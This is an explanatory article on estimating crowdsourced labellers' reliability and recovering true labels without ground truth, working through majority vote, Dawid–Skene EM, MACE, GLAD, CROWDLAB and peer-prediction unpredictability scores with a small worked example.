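# Detecting unreliable and adversarial labellers in crowdsourced training data without ground truth

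## Repeated labels, hidden truth and the kinds of bad labeller

Detecting unreliable labellers without ground truth means judging the people who label training data when nobody has the correct labels to check them against. Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph marked as showing a pedestrian or a mammogram marked as showing a tumour. Companies and researchers often buy these labels from large numbers of strangers through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a practice known as crowdsourcing. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, a picture collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million labels from about 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers.

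A labeller, also called an annotator, worker or rater, is any person or program that assigns labels to items. Some labellers have a motive to deceive. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) mentions students who grade one another's work, and firms that write positive reviews of their own products and negative reviews of their rivals'. Others just want to finish quickly. Internal documents from the labelling company Scale AI, which the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism described, say that contributors flooded a project for training Google's AI with gibberish, incorrect information and machine-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024.

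### A small example and the notation

Suppose five people look at the same six photographs and decide whether each one shows a pedestrian. They write 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Photo 6 | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
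| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Let $x_i$ be the features of item $i$ (for a photograph, its pixels), $z_i$ its true label, and $y_i^{(t)}$ the label that labeller $t$ gives it, following the notation in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016). On photo 4, for instance, $z_4 = 1$ but Ben's label is 0. Whoever runs the project has every $x$ and $y$ but no $z$, so their copy of the table would lack the top row and the last column.

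### Why several people label the same item

To guard against bad labels, a project can have several people label each item and keep the answer most of them gave. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this majority vote as the most common way to secure label quality.

If labellers err independently and each is right with probability $p$, a majority vote of three is correct with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, where the first term is the chance that all three are right and the second the chance that exactly two are. At $p = 0.7$ that comes to 0.784, and with five labellers it rises to 0.837. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out the general formula and pointed out that below $p = 0.5$ the vote gets less accurate as more labellers are added. At $p = 0.4$, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time with three labellers and 32 per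 cent with five.

Unequal labellers cause trouble well above that line. Sheng and colleagues also considered three people with accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their majority vote is right 80 per cent of the time, so the project would do better to use only the best person's labels. Similarly, the vote in the table gets four photos right, while Ana alone gets six. Nobody would know to trust Ana without the top row, however, and a good part of the research on crowdsourcing is about recovering that knowledge.

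Repeated labels also cost money. Liao and colleagues tried to predict, before a labeller answered, whether the answer would be in the minority, and cancelled the assignment if that looked likely. In simulations on two computer-vision datasets, this cut repeated labels by 35 per cent and left more than 99.9 per cent of the majority labels unchanged. They compared their results with the full majority vote, so the study shows how many repeats a vote needs but gives little evidence of whether the vote was right.

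### Gold questions and why they may be missing

A more direct check is the gold question, an item whose answer the organisers already know, mixed in with the ordinary ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier work on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. Under this rule, the number of gold questions each labeller gets is the square root of the number of labels they supply, so someone who labels 400 items would get 20.

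In one of the datasets that Subramanian and colleagues used, three doctors had read 75 mammograms, and the known answers came from biopsies. A project that could afford a biopsy for every image would have little need for the doctors' labels. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) also say, in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, that true labels for enough items are difficult and expensive to get.

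Sometimes there is no single right answer. A paragraph, for example, has many good translations. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the data that people produce for language models, where two careful readers may prefer different replies. Jagabathula and colleagues handle subjective questions by taking the majority opinion of the population as the true label. This convention leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it counts an honest person with an unusual view as mistaken.

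Labellers can also learn to recognise gold questions. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that questions from a small pool soon repeat, and workers flag the ones they have seen before. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good gold question should have a highly certain answer and look like the ordinary items. These two requirements conflict when most ordinary items have uncertain answers, because an item with an obvious answer stands out.

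### Kinds of labeller

Ana is an accurate labeller. Ben is a careless one who looks at the photographs and gets most of them right. Labellers can make errors like his without bad intent. In Liao and colleagues' data, ambiguous images, differences in skill and tiredness within a shift all predicted disagreement with the majority.

Carla is a random labeller, often called a spammer. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as someone whose answers do not depend on the true label. Carla answers 1 on two of the three photos with a pedestrian and on two of the three without, so her answer does not change the odds that a photo contains a pedestrian. A person who answers 1 nine times in ten, whatever the photo shows, is also random in this sense.

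Dan is an extreme case of this. He is a constant labeller, a random labeller who gives the same answer to almost everything. This can be a shrewd strategy, and Jagabathula and colleagues mention workers who always answer 1 because they know that 1 is the more common true label. They also proved that flagging everyone who only answers 1 can misclassify nearly everybody, because when almost all the true labels are 1, accurate labellers give unbroken runs of 1 too.

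Eve is an inverting labeller, which means she is wrong more often than if she guessed at random. She may have read the instructions backwards, or she may mean harm. But she can clearly tell which photos contain pedestrians, so Raykar and Yu do not count people like her as spammers. Anyone who knew that she inverts her answers could reverse them and have a perfect set of labels.

Some adversaries are wrong only on chosen items, a pattern that an overall error rate hides. Someone who labelled honestly except on pictures from one street would produce exactly Ben's row, with its single error on photo 4. Jagabathula and colleagues list related habits that an overall error rate also hides, such as working carefully on the first few items and guessing on the rest, or giving one answer to certain types of item regardless of the truth.

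Colluding labellers coordinate their errors so that they agree on wrong answers. On photos 2 and 6, Carla, Dan and Eve all answer 1 and outvote Ana and Ben. Their agreement here is an accident of three different habits, but three colluders could produce the same labels. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* treats the extreme case, in which almost half of the labellers may choose their errors item by item and collude perfectly.

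### Accuracy, confusion matrices and independence

Labeller accuracy is the probability that a labeller gives the correct label. Ben's six answers give an estimate of 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy is easy to understand, but Raykar and Yu point out that it depends on how common each true label is as well as on the labeller's skill.

A confusion matrix keeps the two apart. It is a table with a row for each possible truth $c$ and a column for each possible answer $k$, and each cell holds the probability that the labeller answers $k$ when the truth is $c$. (Some authors swap rows and columns.) Take a labeller who spots 90 per cent of pedestrians but also reports one in 40 per cent of empty streets:

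| | Answers 1 | Answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truth is 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If half the photos contain pedestrians, this person's accuracy is 0.75. If only a tenth do, it falls to 0.63, though the labeller has not changed. On the second set, a constant labeller who always answers 0 would reach 0.90. The matrix shows the problem, because its rows are all identical for any random labeller, including a constant one.

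Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the true label is fixed, one labeller's errors carry no information about another's. If two people are each right 80 per cent of the time whatever the true label, they should both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the items. If one copies the other, they are both wrong on 20 per cent. Copying and collusion violate the assumption, and so do hard items, since a blurred photograph raises everyone's chance of error at once. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, still the standard starting point, assumes conditional independence and gives each labeller a confusion matrix. The expectation-maximization algorithm can then estimate the matrices and the hidden labels together.

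### Finding labellers, recovering labels, training classifiers

A project may want to identify bad labellers, recover the correct labels, or just train a classifier that works on new items. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Jagabathula and colleagues set out to find bad labellers, and say that most earlier work aimed to recover labels instead.

Eve's case shows that meeting one of the first two goals doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A detector can correctly flag her, but discarding her answers, the natural next step, leaves the other four labellers tied on photos 2 and 6. Reversing her answers instead gives a majority that is right on all six photos.

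Recovering the correct labels is also a different goal from training an accurate classifier. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees on examples with simulated labelling errors and found that accuracy on new items depended on both the number of examples and the quality of their labels. When labels were right only half the time, adding examples didn't help. On a fixed budget, paying to relabel an old item leaves less money for labelling new ones, and either can be the better choice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways to build the system. The first combines the labels into a single estimate per item, then trains the classifier on those estimates as if they were true. The second trains the classifier directly on all the raw labels while estimating the labellers' error patterns. They find that the first requires less computation, but the second often performs better, possibly because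 it also uses the features $x$.

Papers often use the same metric for different goals, which adds to the confusion. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Subramanian and colleagues report the AUC for a classifier, where the positive cases are items whose true label is 1. When the AUC is used to evaluate a detector, the positive cases are bad labellers.

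A crude detector might rank people by how often they differ from the majority vote. In the table, Eve differs four times, Ben three times, Ana twice, and Carla and Dan once each. If Carla, Dan and Eve are the bad labellers, the detector ranks the bad labeller higher in only two of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good labeller. Its AUC is therefore 0.33, worse than chance. The detector does badly because comparing people with the majority vote requires most labellers to be honest, and three of the five here are not.

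### What other people's answers reveal

Examining one person's answers in isolation exposes only the cruder kinds of bad labeller. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, built a test based on how a labeller moves from one answer to the next, and set it to wrongly flag 5 per cent of credible workers. With 70 to 80 items per person, it missed under 1 per cent of simulated labellers who favoured one answer, about 5 per cent of those who alternated between two, and 82 per cent of those who guessed at random. The random guessers' sequences looked much like honest ones because the true labels also arrive in random order.

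When the truth is hidden, other people's answers provide evidence about a labeller's reliability. Labellers who track the truth agree with one another more often than chance allows, because their answers depend on the same hidden label. Suppose half the true labels are 1, and two people are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They agree on 68 per cent of items, when they are both right or both wrong. Either of them agrees with a coin-tosser on 50 per cent of items, and with someone who is right only 20 per cent of the time on 32 per cent. These agreement rates can be measured without knowing $z$ for any item. Subramanian and colleagues used this to measure each labeller by how well that person's label can be predicted from $x$ and everyone else's labels. If conditional independence holds, the others' labels can improve the prediction only through what they reveal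 about $z$, so if they don't improve it, the labeller is probably not responding to the truth.

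## Estimating labellers' error rates together with the hidden labels

To predict one person's label from everyone else's, a project needs to know how often each person errs and in which direction. Counting those errors requires the true labels, which the project doesn't have, and working out the true labels by a weighted vote requires the error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates both together for patient records, which contain errors and for which nobody knows the patient's true response.

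### The likelihood and the two updates

Let $q_c$ be the share of items whose true label is $c$, and let $\pi^{(t)}_{ck}$ be the entry for truth $c$ and answer $k$ in labeller $t$'s confusion matrix. The model treats the labels as the result of a simple random process. Each item draws a true label with probabilities $q_c$, and each labeller then draws an answer from the row of their own matrix that belongs to that truth. Since the truth is hidden, the probability of the labels on one item is a sum over every possible truth. Multiplying over the items gives the likelihood of the whole table:

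$$L=\prod_i\sum_c q_c\prod_t \pi^{(t)}_{c,\,y_i^{(t)}}$$

The inner product covers only the people who labelled item $i$, so missing labels aren't a problem. Multiplying the probabilities of their labels is valid only if those labels are conditionally independent.

The aim is to find the $q$ and $\pi$ that make $L$ as large as possible. The sum inside the product rules out a direct solution, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two easy calculations. The E-step takes the current error rates and uses Bayes' rule to work out $\mu_{ic}$, the probability that item $i$ has true label $c$:

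$$\mu_{ic}=\frac{q_c\prod_t \pi^{(t)}_{c,\,y_i^{(t)}}}{\sum_{c'} q_{c'}\prod_t \pi^{(t)}_{c',\,y_i^{(t)}}}$$

The M-step takes those probabilities and recomputes the error rates, with $N$ the number of items:

$$\pi^{(t)}_{ck}=\frac{\sum_i \mu_{ic}\,\mathbb{1}[y_i^{(t)}=k]}{\sum_i \mu_{ic}},\qquad q_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mu_{ic}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums for $\pi^{(t)}$ cover only the items that labeller $t$ answered. This is the same counting as with known labels, except that a photo with a 0.7 probability of showing a pedestrian adds 0.7 to the count of pedestrian photos and 0.3 to the count of empty-street photos.

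### One round by hand

This example uses only Ana, Ben and Carla from the table of six photographs. Carla is the poor labeller because she answers at random. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) start the algorithm from the vote, so each photo's initial probability of showing a pedestrian is the share of labellers who answered 1.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Photo 6 |
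|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Starting probability | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| After one round | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

With two classes, two numbers determine a labeller's confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the probability of answering 1 when the true label is 1, and specificity is the probability of answering 0 when the true label is 0.

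The M-step comes first. The starting probabilities add up to 3, so the estimated share of photos with a pedestrian is 3/6, or one half. Ana answered 1 on photos 1, 3 and 4, whose probabilities add up to 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 7/3. Dividing by the total of 3 gives her an estimated sensitivity of 7/9. The same calculation for her 0 answers, using the probabilities that a photo has no pedestrian, gives her a specificity of 7/9. Ben's sensitivity and specificity are 5/9 and 8/9, and Carla's are 7/9 and 4/9.

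The E-step now updates the probability that each photo shows a pedestrian. On photo 4, Ana answered 1, Ben 0 and Carla 1. If the photo shows a pedestrian, the probability of those three answers is 7/9 × 4/9 × 7/9 = 196/729. If it doesn't, the probability is 2/9 × 8/9 × 5/9 = 80/729. Photos with and without a pedestrian are equally common, so the new probability of a pedestrian is 196/(196 + 80), or 0.71. On photo 3, where Ana and Ben answered 1 and Carla 0, the same calculation gives 70/(70 + 8), or 0.90.

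Photos 3 and 4 both began with two votes to one. They part because photo 3 has the backing of Ana and Ben, while photo 4 relies on Carla. Raykar and colleagues show that the E-step amounts to a weighted vote on the scale of log-odds, in which a labeller with sensitivity $\alpha$ and specificity $\beta$ has the weight

$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

In this round, Ana's weight is 2.5, Ben's is 2.3 and Carla's is 1.0. The next M-step estimates Carla's sensitivity as 0.68 and her specificity as 0.34, close to the true values of 2/3 and 1/3, which lowers her weight to 0.08. By these estimates, she answers 1 with probability 0.68 when there is a pedestrian and 0.66 when there isn't, so Ana's and Ben's labels hardly help to predict hers. An inverting labeller like Eve would have a negative weight, so her vote would count for the opposite answer.

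### Where the rounds end

No round of EM can lower the likelihood. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve but that may not be the best one. Running EM from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood reduces this risk. The starting point also determines which label is which, because swapping 0 and 1 among the hidden labels and adjusting everybody's error rates to match gives another solution with exactly the same likelihood. Starting from the vote makes EM more likely to reach the solution in which most people are right most of the time.

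The solution with the highest likelihood can be wrong when data are scarce. If the rounds continue in the example, the probability that photo 4's label is 1 falls slowly, dropping below one half within about a dozen rounds. EM ends up wrongly labelling photo 4 as 0 and treating Ben as perfect. Carla's vote carries almost no information, so the label depends on whether Ana or Ben is more reliable, and six photos are too few to tell. The likelihood of the false solution is about 1.2 times that of the correct labels with their best-fitting error rates. Majority vote labels all six photos correctly.

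On larger tables, EM usually recovers more of the true labels than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 items with three labels each, drawn from twelve labellers, two of them adversarial. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2 per cent of the true labels, compared with 81.2 per cent for majority vote. Without the adversaries, the gap narrowed to 3.0–3.5 percentage points, which suggests that much of the method's advantage comes from handling labellers who do worse than chance. When labellers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the gap widened to 8.7–10.8 points, because the confusion matrix has separate rates for the two kinds of error.

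### Using the features of the items

The Dawid–Skene model ignores what the items look like. Before anyone labels a photo, its probability of showing a pedestrian is $q_1$, whether it shows a crowded pavement or an empty motorway. Raykar and colleagues replaced this constant with the output of a classifier, a logistic regression on the item's features:

$$P(z_i=1\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top x_i}}$$

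The E-step is otherwise unchanged. The M-step counts errors as before and also refits the weights $w$, treating the probabilities $\mu_i$ as labels. The classifier therefore learns from the labellers, and its predictions help to estimate their error rates. If a labeller disagrees with the others on an item, the classifier's prediction, informed by similar items, can support that labeller's answer.

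They tested this on 2,115 regions of mammograms, 497 of them cancerous according to biopsies. Five simulated radiologists labelled the regions, two of them experts and three little better than guessing. The classifier's AUC was 0.913 with the joint method, 0.882 when trained on majority votes and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. In another comparison, estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave an AUC of 0.884, and doing both together gave 0.905. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, since the simulated radiologists erred exactly as the model assumes and the AUCs come from the training data. On 75 breast MRI lesions labelled by four real radiologists, with each lesion held out in turn, the AUC was 0.879 for the joint method and 0.828 for majority vote.

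The model still gives each person the same error rates on every item with the same true label. In a footnote, Raykar and colleagues concede that this is "not entirely true", because some radiologists are good at spotting particular kinds of lesion. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, dropped the assumption. They kept the logistic classifier for the true label and gave each labeller a second logistic function, for the probability of being correct on an item with features $x$:

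$$\eta_t(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_t^\top x+\gamma_t)}}$$

The weight vector $w_t$ describes which features make items easier or harder for labeller $t$, and the offset $\gamma_t$ sets the labeller's general level of accuracy. Under Dawid–Skene, the adversary who mislabels only pictures from one street would look merely careless. This model could show that the same person is accurate in general but inaccurate on that street, provided that the features identify it. The model also makes a weaker independence assumption, because errors need to be independent only once both the true label and the features are fixed. If blur is one of the features, the mistakes that it causes in everyone don't break this assumption.

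With $D$ features, Yan and colleagues' model needs $D+1$ parameters per labeller, instead of the two in Raykar's model. The mammogram data had 27 features, so five radiologists would need 140 parameters instead of ten. Twenty labelled images are too few to estimate one person's 28 parameters. Unlike Raykar's model, this one doesn't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms, because $\eta_t(x)$ is a single probability of being correct. Yan and colleagues report that expertise varied across items in real tasks, and that their models beat those with fixed accuracies.

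### Earnest answers and habits

Going the other way, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, made the labeller model simpler. They worried that a model with too many parameters would fit coincidences in the data. In MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, labeller $t$ answers each item in earnest with probability $\theta_t$ and then always gives the correct label. Otherwise the labeller ignores the item and answers from a fixed habit, a set of probabilities $\xi_{tk}$ over the possible labels. The resulting confusion matrix is

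$$P(y^{(t)}=k\mid z=c)=\theta_t\,\mathbb{1}[k=c]+(1-\theta_t)\,\xi_{tk}$$

Dan has $\theta = 0$ and a habit of always answering 1. Carla also has $\theta = 0$, but her habit is to answer 1 two times in three. With ten possible labels, MACE needs ten numbers per labeller, whereas a full confusion matrix needs 90. MACE assumes that labellers are always right when they try. The paper acknowledges that this is untrue, but the simplification makes it possible to focus the model on answers unrelated to the truth.

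Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on simulated data with 100 items and 20 labellers, ten of whom answered each item. They varied the number of good labellers, who were right 95 per cent of the time, from none to ten. The rest either guessed at random or always chose the first label. MACE needed fewer good labellers than majority vote to reach good accuracy, and it performed better against random guessers than against constant labellers. A second version, whose prior assumed that a person either nearly always tries or hardly ever does, performed worse than the plain version when most labellers were bad.

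The adversaries in this test were lazy, and MACE cannot model labellers who do worse than chance. With two labels, the sensitivity and specificity it assigns to a labeller always add up to $1+\theta_t$, which is never below 1. Eve's add up to 0. The best MACE can do is set her $\theta$ to 0 and ignore her answers, whereas Dawid–Skene could reverse them.

On three sets of real language tasks from Mechanical Turk, Hovy and colleagues checked whether $\theta_t$ tracked each worker's true accuracy. The version with the prior gave correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 on all three, against 0.73 to 0.81 for a worker's average agreement with others. The plain version did well on two tasks, but its correlation was only 0.44 on the third, where almost all workers were nearly always right and so differed little in accuracy. The recovered labels improved less over majority vote. MACE was right on 93, 94 and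 99 per cent of items in the three tasks, and majority vote on 90, 93 and 99 per cent.

### A trained classifier as one more voice

All these models become unreliable when many items have only one or two labels, which is common on a tight budget. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, proposed a method for this case that needs no EM. The three worked at Cleanlab, the company that distributes the code. Their method takes any classifier that outputs probabilities, trains it on the majority-vote labels, and averages its predictions with the labellers' answers:

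$$\hat p(z_i=k)=\frac{w_M\,\hat p_M(k\mid x_i)+\sum_t w_t\,\hat p_t(k)}{w_M+\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $\hat p_M$ is the classifier's prediction for an item that it did not see in training. A labeller's answer becomes a prediction $\hat p_t$ that puts probability $P$ on the chosen label and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The same $P$ serves everybody, and it equals the average rate of agreement with the majority on items that have several labels. The weights carry the differences between people. If $s_t$ is how often labeller $t$ agrees with the others on shared items, and $A$ is how often the most common label overall matches the majority vote, then

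$$w_t=1-\frac{1-s_t}{1-A}$$

A labeller who agrees with others no more often than $A$ gets no weight. The classifier's weight is calculated similarly, then multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item. Suppose a classifier with weight 1.5 gives a photo a 0.9 probability of showing a pedestrian, and the only labeller, with weight 0.5, says there is none. If $P$ is 0.8, the combined probability is (1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2)/2, or about 0.73, which still favours a pedestrian. If five such labellers all said no, it would be about 0.46.

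The method rates a labeller by averaging two quantities: how often they agree with the combined labels, and how probable each of their answers is under the combined predictions. A mistake on an ambiguous picture therefore lowers the rating less than a mistake on an obvious one.

Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by many people. They made a difficult version by adding labellers from the worst upwards until every image had at least one label, which took 511 people. Each method then ranked the majority-vote labels by how likely they seemed to be wrong. With the weaker of two classifiers, wrong labels were 17.8 times as common in CROWDLAB's top 100 as in a random sample, compared with 13.3 times for Dawid–Skene and 6.3 for simple agreement. The classifier's predictions alone did slightly better, at 19.2. CROWDLAB did best in the top 10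 and the top 500, and Goh and colleagues found it best overall, including at rating labellers, but much of the gain evidently comes from using the images themselves.

Adding the classifier to Dawid–Skene as an extra labeller worked less well in this test, and the figure for the top 100 fell from 13.3 to 8.6. The classifier had learned from the same people's majority votes, so it probably repeated some of their errors, while Dawid–Skene counted its agreement with them as independent support. CROWDLAB has a related weakness because it uses the majority vote to train the classifier and to estimate both $P$ and the classifier's weight, so incorrect majority votes distort all three.

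### Few labels, shared errors and hard items

With $K$ possible labels, each labeller's full confusion matrix has $K(K-1)$ free entries. Ten possible labels give 90 entries per labeller, or 9,000 for a hundred labellers, so a person who has labelled only 50 items has supplied fewer answers than there are entries to estimate. One remedy is a simpler model, such as the one-coin model that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, which gives each labeller a single accuracy and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong labels. Another is a prior, which Raykar and colleagues apply by adding imaginary observations to each person's record, so that a handful of answers can't produce an estimated error rate of exactly 0 or 1. Both remedies make new labellers look more alike than they are, so a detector will be slow to separate a bad newcomer from a good one.

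Dependent errors do more damage, and collecting more labels doesn't fix the problem. Suppose five accounts all copy one person who is right 80 per cent of the time, and both labels are equally common. One such answer gives odds of 4 to 1. A model that treats the five answers as independent multiplies their odds to get 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 0.999, although the answer is still right only 80 per cent of the time. This happens even when the model uses the correct accuracy for every account. EM would tend to overestimate that accuracy as well, because accounts that always agree with each other appear to be accurate.

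Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that wrongly assuming labellers are independent can cause errors that persist however many labellers there are. In their construction, every labeller is individually better than chance, but on items of one true class the labellers tend to give the same answer, which is sometimes wrong. A method that assumes independence treats the near-unanimous vote as decisive and keeps mislabelling a fixed share of items as the crowd grows. The error rate falls towards zero when the method is given the correct dependence structure, because it can then use the strength of the agreement as a clue to the true class.

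When language models are used as labellers, their errors can be far from independent. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, had three models classify descriptions of grants on US tax filings, and compared the results with people's readings of 651 of the texts. On 3.8 per cent of those texts, all three models differed from the human reference, compared with the 0.2 per cent expected if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that correlated errors make a panel of nine language models worth only about two independent ones, and that established aggregation methods cannot make up the loss.

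Koomullil cautions that the 3.8 per cent does not in itself test conditional independence. Some texts may simply be hard for any reader, and hard items cause a further error when labellers see different ones. If Ben gets the night-time photographs and Ana the daytime ones, Dawid–Skene will rate Ben as the worse labeller even if the two are equally skilled. GLAD, a 2009 model whose name stands for generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties, gives each item a parameter of its own:

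$$P(\text{labeller } t \text{ is correct on item } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_t b_i}}$$

*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) explains that ability $a_t$ is positive for someone who is right more often than not, zero for a random guesser and negative for an inverting labeller, and that a larger $b_i$ means an easier item. A person with ability 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when $b_i$ is 1 and 55 per cent of the time when it is 0.1. An error on the harder item is weaker evidence of low ability, so GLAD lowers its estimate of the person's ability by less.

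In GLAD, however, the probability of a correct label never falls below one half for people of positive ability. A hard item can reduce a good labeller to guessing, but the model cannot represent an item that misleads them. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the models that examiners use to grade test questions and candidates. The simplest one uses ability minus difficulty in place of GLAD's product. A person of ability 2 is right only 12 per cent of the time on an item of difficulty 4, so the model can represent a trick question that fools most careful people. On most of six datasets, abilities and difficulties estimated without the true labels correlated highly with those estimated from them, though the match tended to be worse for models with more parameters. Adding difficulty parameters does not always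 improve accuracy, either. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, MACE, which has none, matched the 93 per cent accuracy of an older model that has them.

### How far to trust the probabilities

These models output probabilities as well as labels, and a project may use the probabilities to decide which items to check again. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the labels given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on 39 human-labelled datasets in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. They grouped labels by the method's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, a measure known as the expected calibration error.

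| Method | Calibration error, in percentage points | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| CrowdFM (a neural network pretrained on synthetic crowds) | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The raw errors are similar in size but opposite in direction. Majority vote is underconfident when the share of votes is used as its probability. If five independent labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time and split three to two, the vote share is 0.6, but the majority is right with probability 0.8. Dawid–Skene and the other models are overconfident. Singer and colleagues proved that the ideal Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its model of the labellers is true, so the overconfidence on real data points to false assumptions or badly estimated error rates. Unrecognised copying, as in the case of the five accounts, would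 make the models more overconfident.

Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $T = 5$, it turns the five accounts' odds of 1,024 to 1 back into the correct 4 to 1. It more than halved the calibration error of all three models in the table, but it applies the same $T$ to items with very different amounts of copying. Finding $T$ also requires a set of items with known labels, which many projects lack.

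Classifiers trained on crowd labels have a similar problem. Wullschleger and colleagues compared methods that learn from the raw labels and found that several improved on majority vote in F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. None significantly improved both F1 and calibration, and the methods with the best F1 seemed miscalibrated.

Overconfidence about the hidden labels also distorts the estimates of labellers' error rates. If a labeller contradicts a wrong label to which the model gives a probability of 0.999, the M-step counts almost a whole error against them, compared with four-fifths of an error at a probability of 0.8. The unpredictability score of Subramanian and colleagues magnifies the difference because it sums the negative logarithms of such predicted probabilities. An honest answer with a true probability of 0.2 should add 1.6 to a labeller's score, but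 it adds 6.9 if the model gives it a probability of 0.001.

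## Scoring a labeller by how well the others predict their labels

Once a project has estimated everyone's error rates, it can hide one person's answer to an item, predict it from everyone else's answers, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. This approach, called peer prediction, began as a way to pay people for honest reports. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the first such scheme, from 2005, which scored each person by how well their report predicted that of a randomly chosen peer. Subramanian and colleagues look for adversaries with a score that works in the opposite direction, using the peers' labels to predict the person's own. The direction matters for people like Dan, who answers 1 to everything.

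### The predicted probability of one label

Let $y_i^{(-k)}$ stand for the labels that everyone except labeller $k$ gave item $i$. The probability of $k$'s label given theirs is the probability of all the labels together, divided by the probability of the others' labels alone. As in the Dawid–Skene likelihood, each of these is a sum over the possible truths:

$$p(y_i^{(k)}\mid y_i^{(-k)},x_i)=\frac{\sum_z p(z\mid x_i)\prod_t p(y_i^{(t)}\mid z,x_i)}{\sum_z p(z\mid x_i)\prod_{t\neq k} p(y_i^{(t)}\mid z,x_i)}$$

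The products assume conditional independence. The top and bottom differ only in that the top includes $k$'s own label, so the ratio simplifies to

$$\sum_z p(z\mid y_i^{(-k)},x_i)\;p(y_i^{(k)}\mid z,x_i)$$

The first factor is the probability that the true label is $z$, according to the classifier and the other labellers. The second is the probability that $k$ would give this label if $z$ were the true label. Subramanian and colleagues take both from the model in which each labeller's accuracy varies with the features. The formula works just as well with Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices and no features, in which case $p(z\mid x_i)$ is the share of items in class $z$.

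The unpredictability score adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the items that $k$ labelled:

$$S_k=-\sum_i \ln p(y_i^{(k)}\mid y_i^{(-k)},x_i)$$

A label that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. A label with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 nats. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Yan and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the shorter paper, call the same sum a spammer score.

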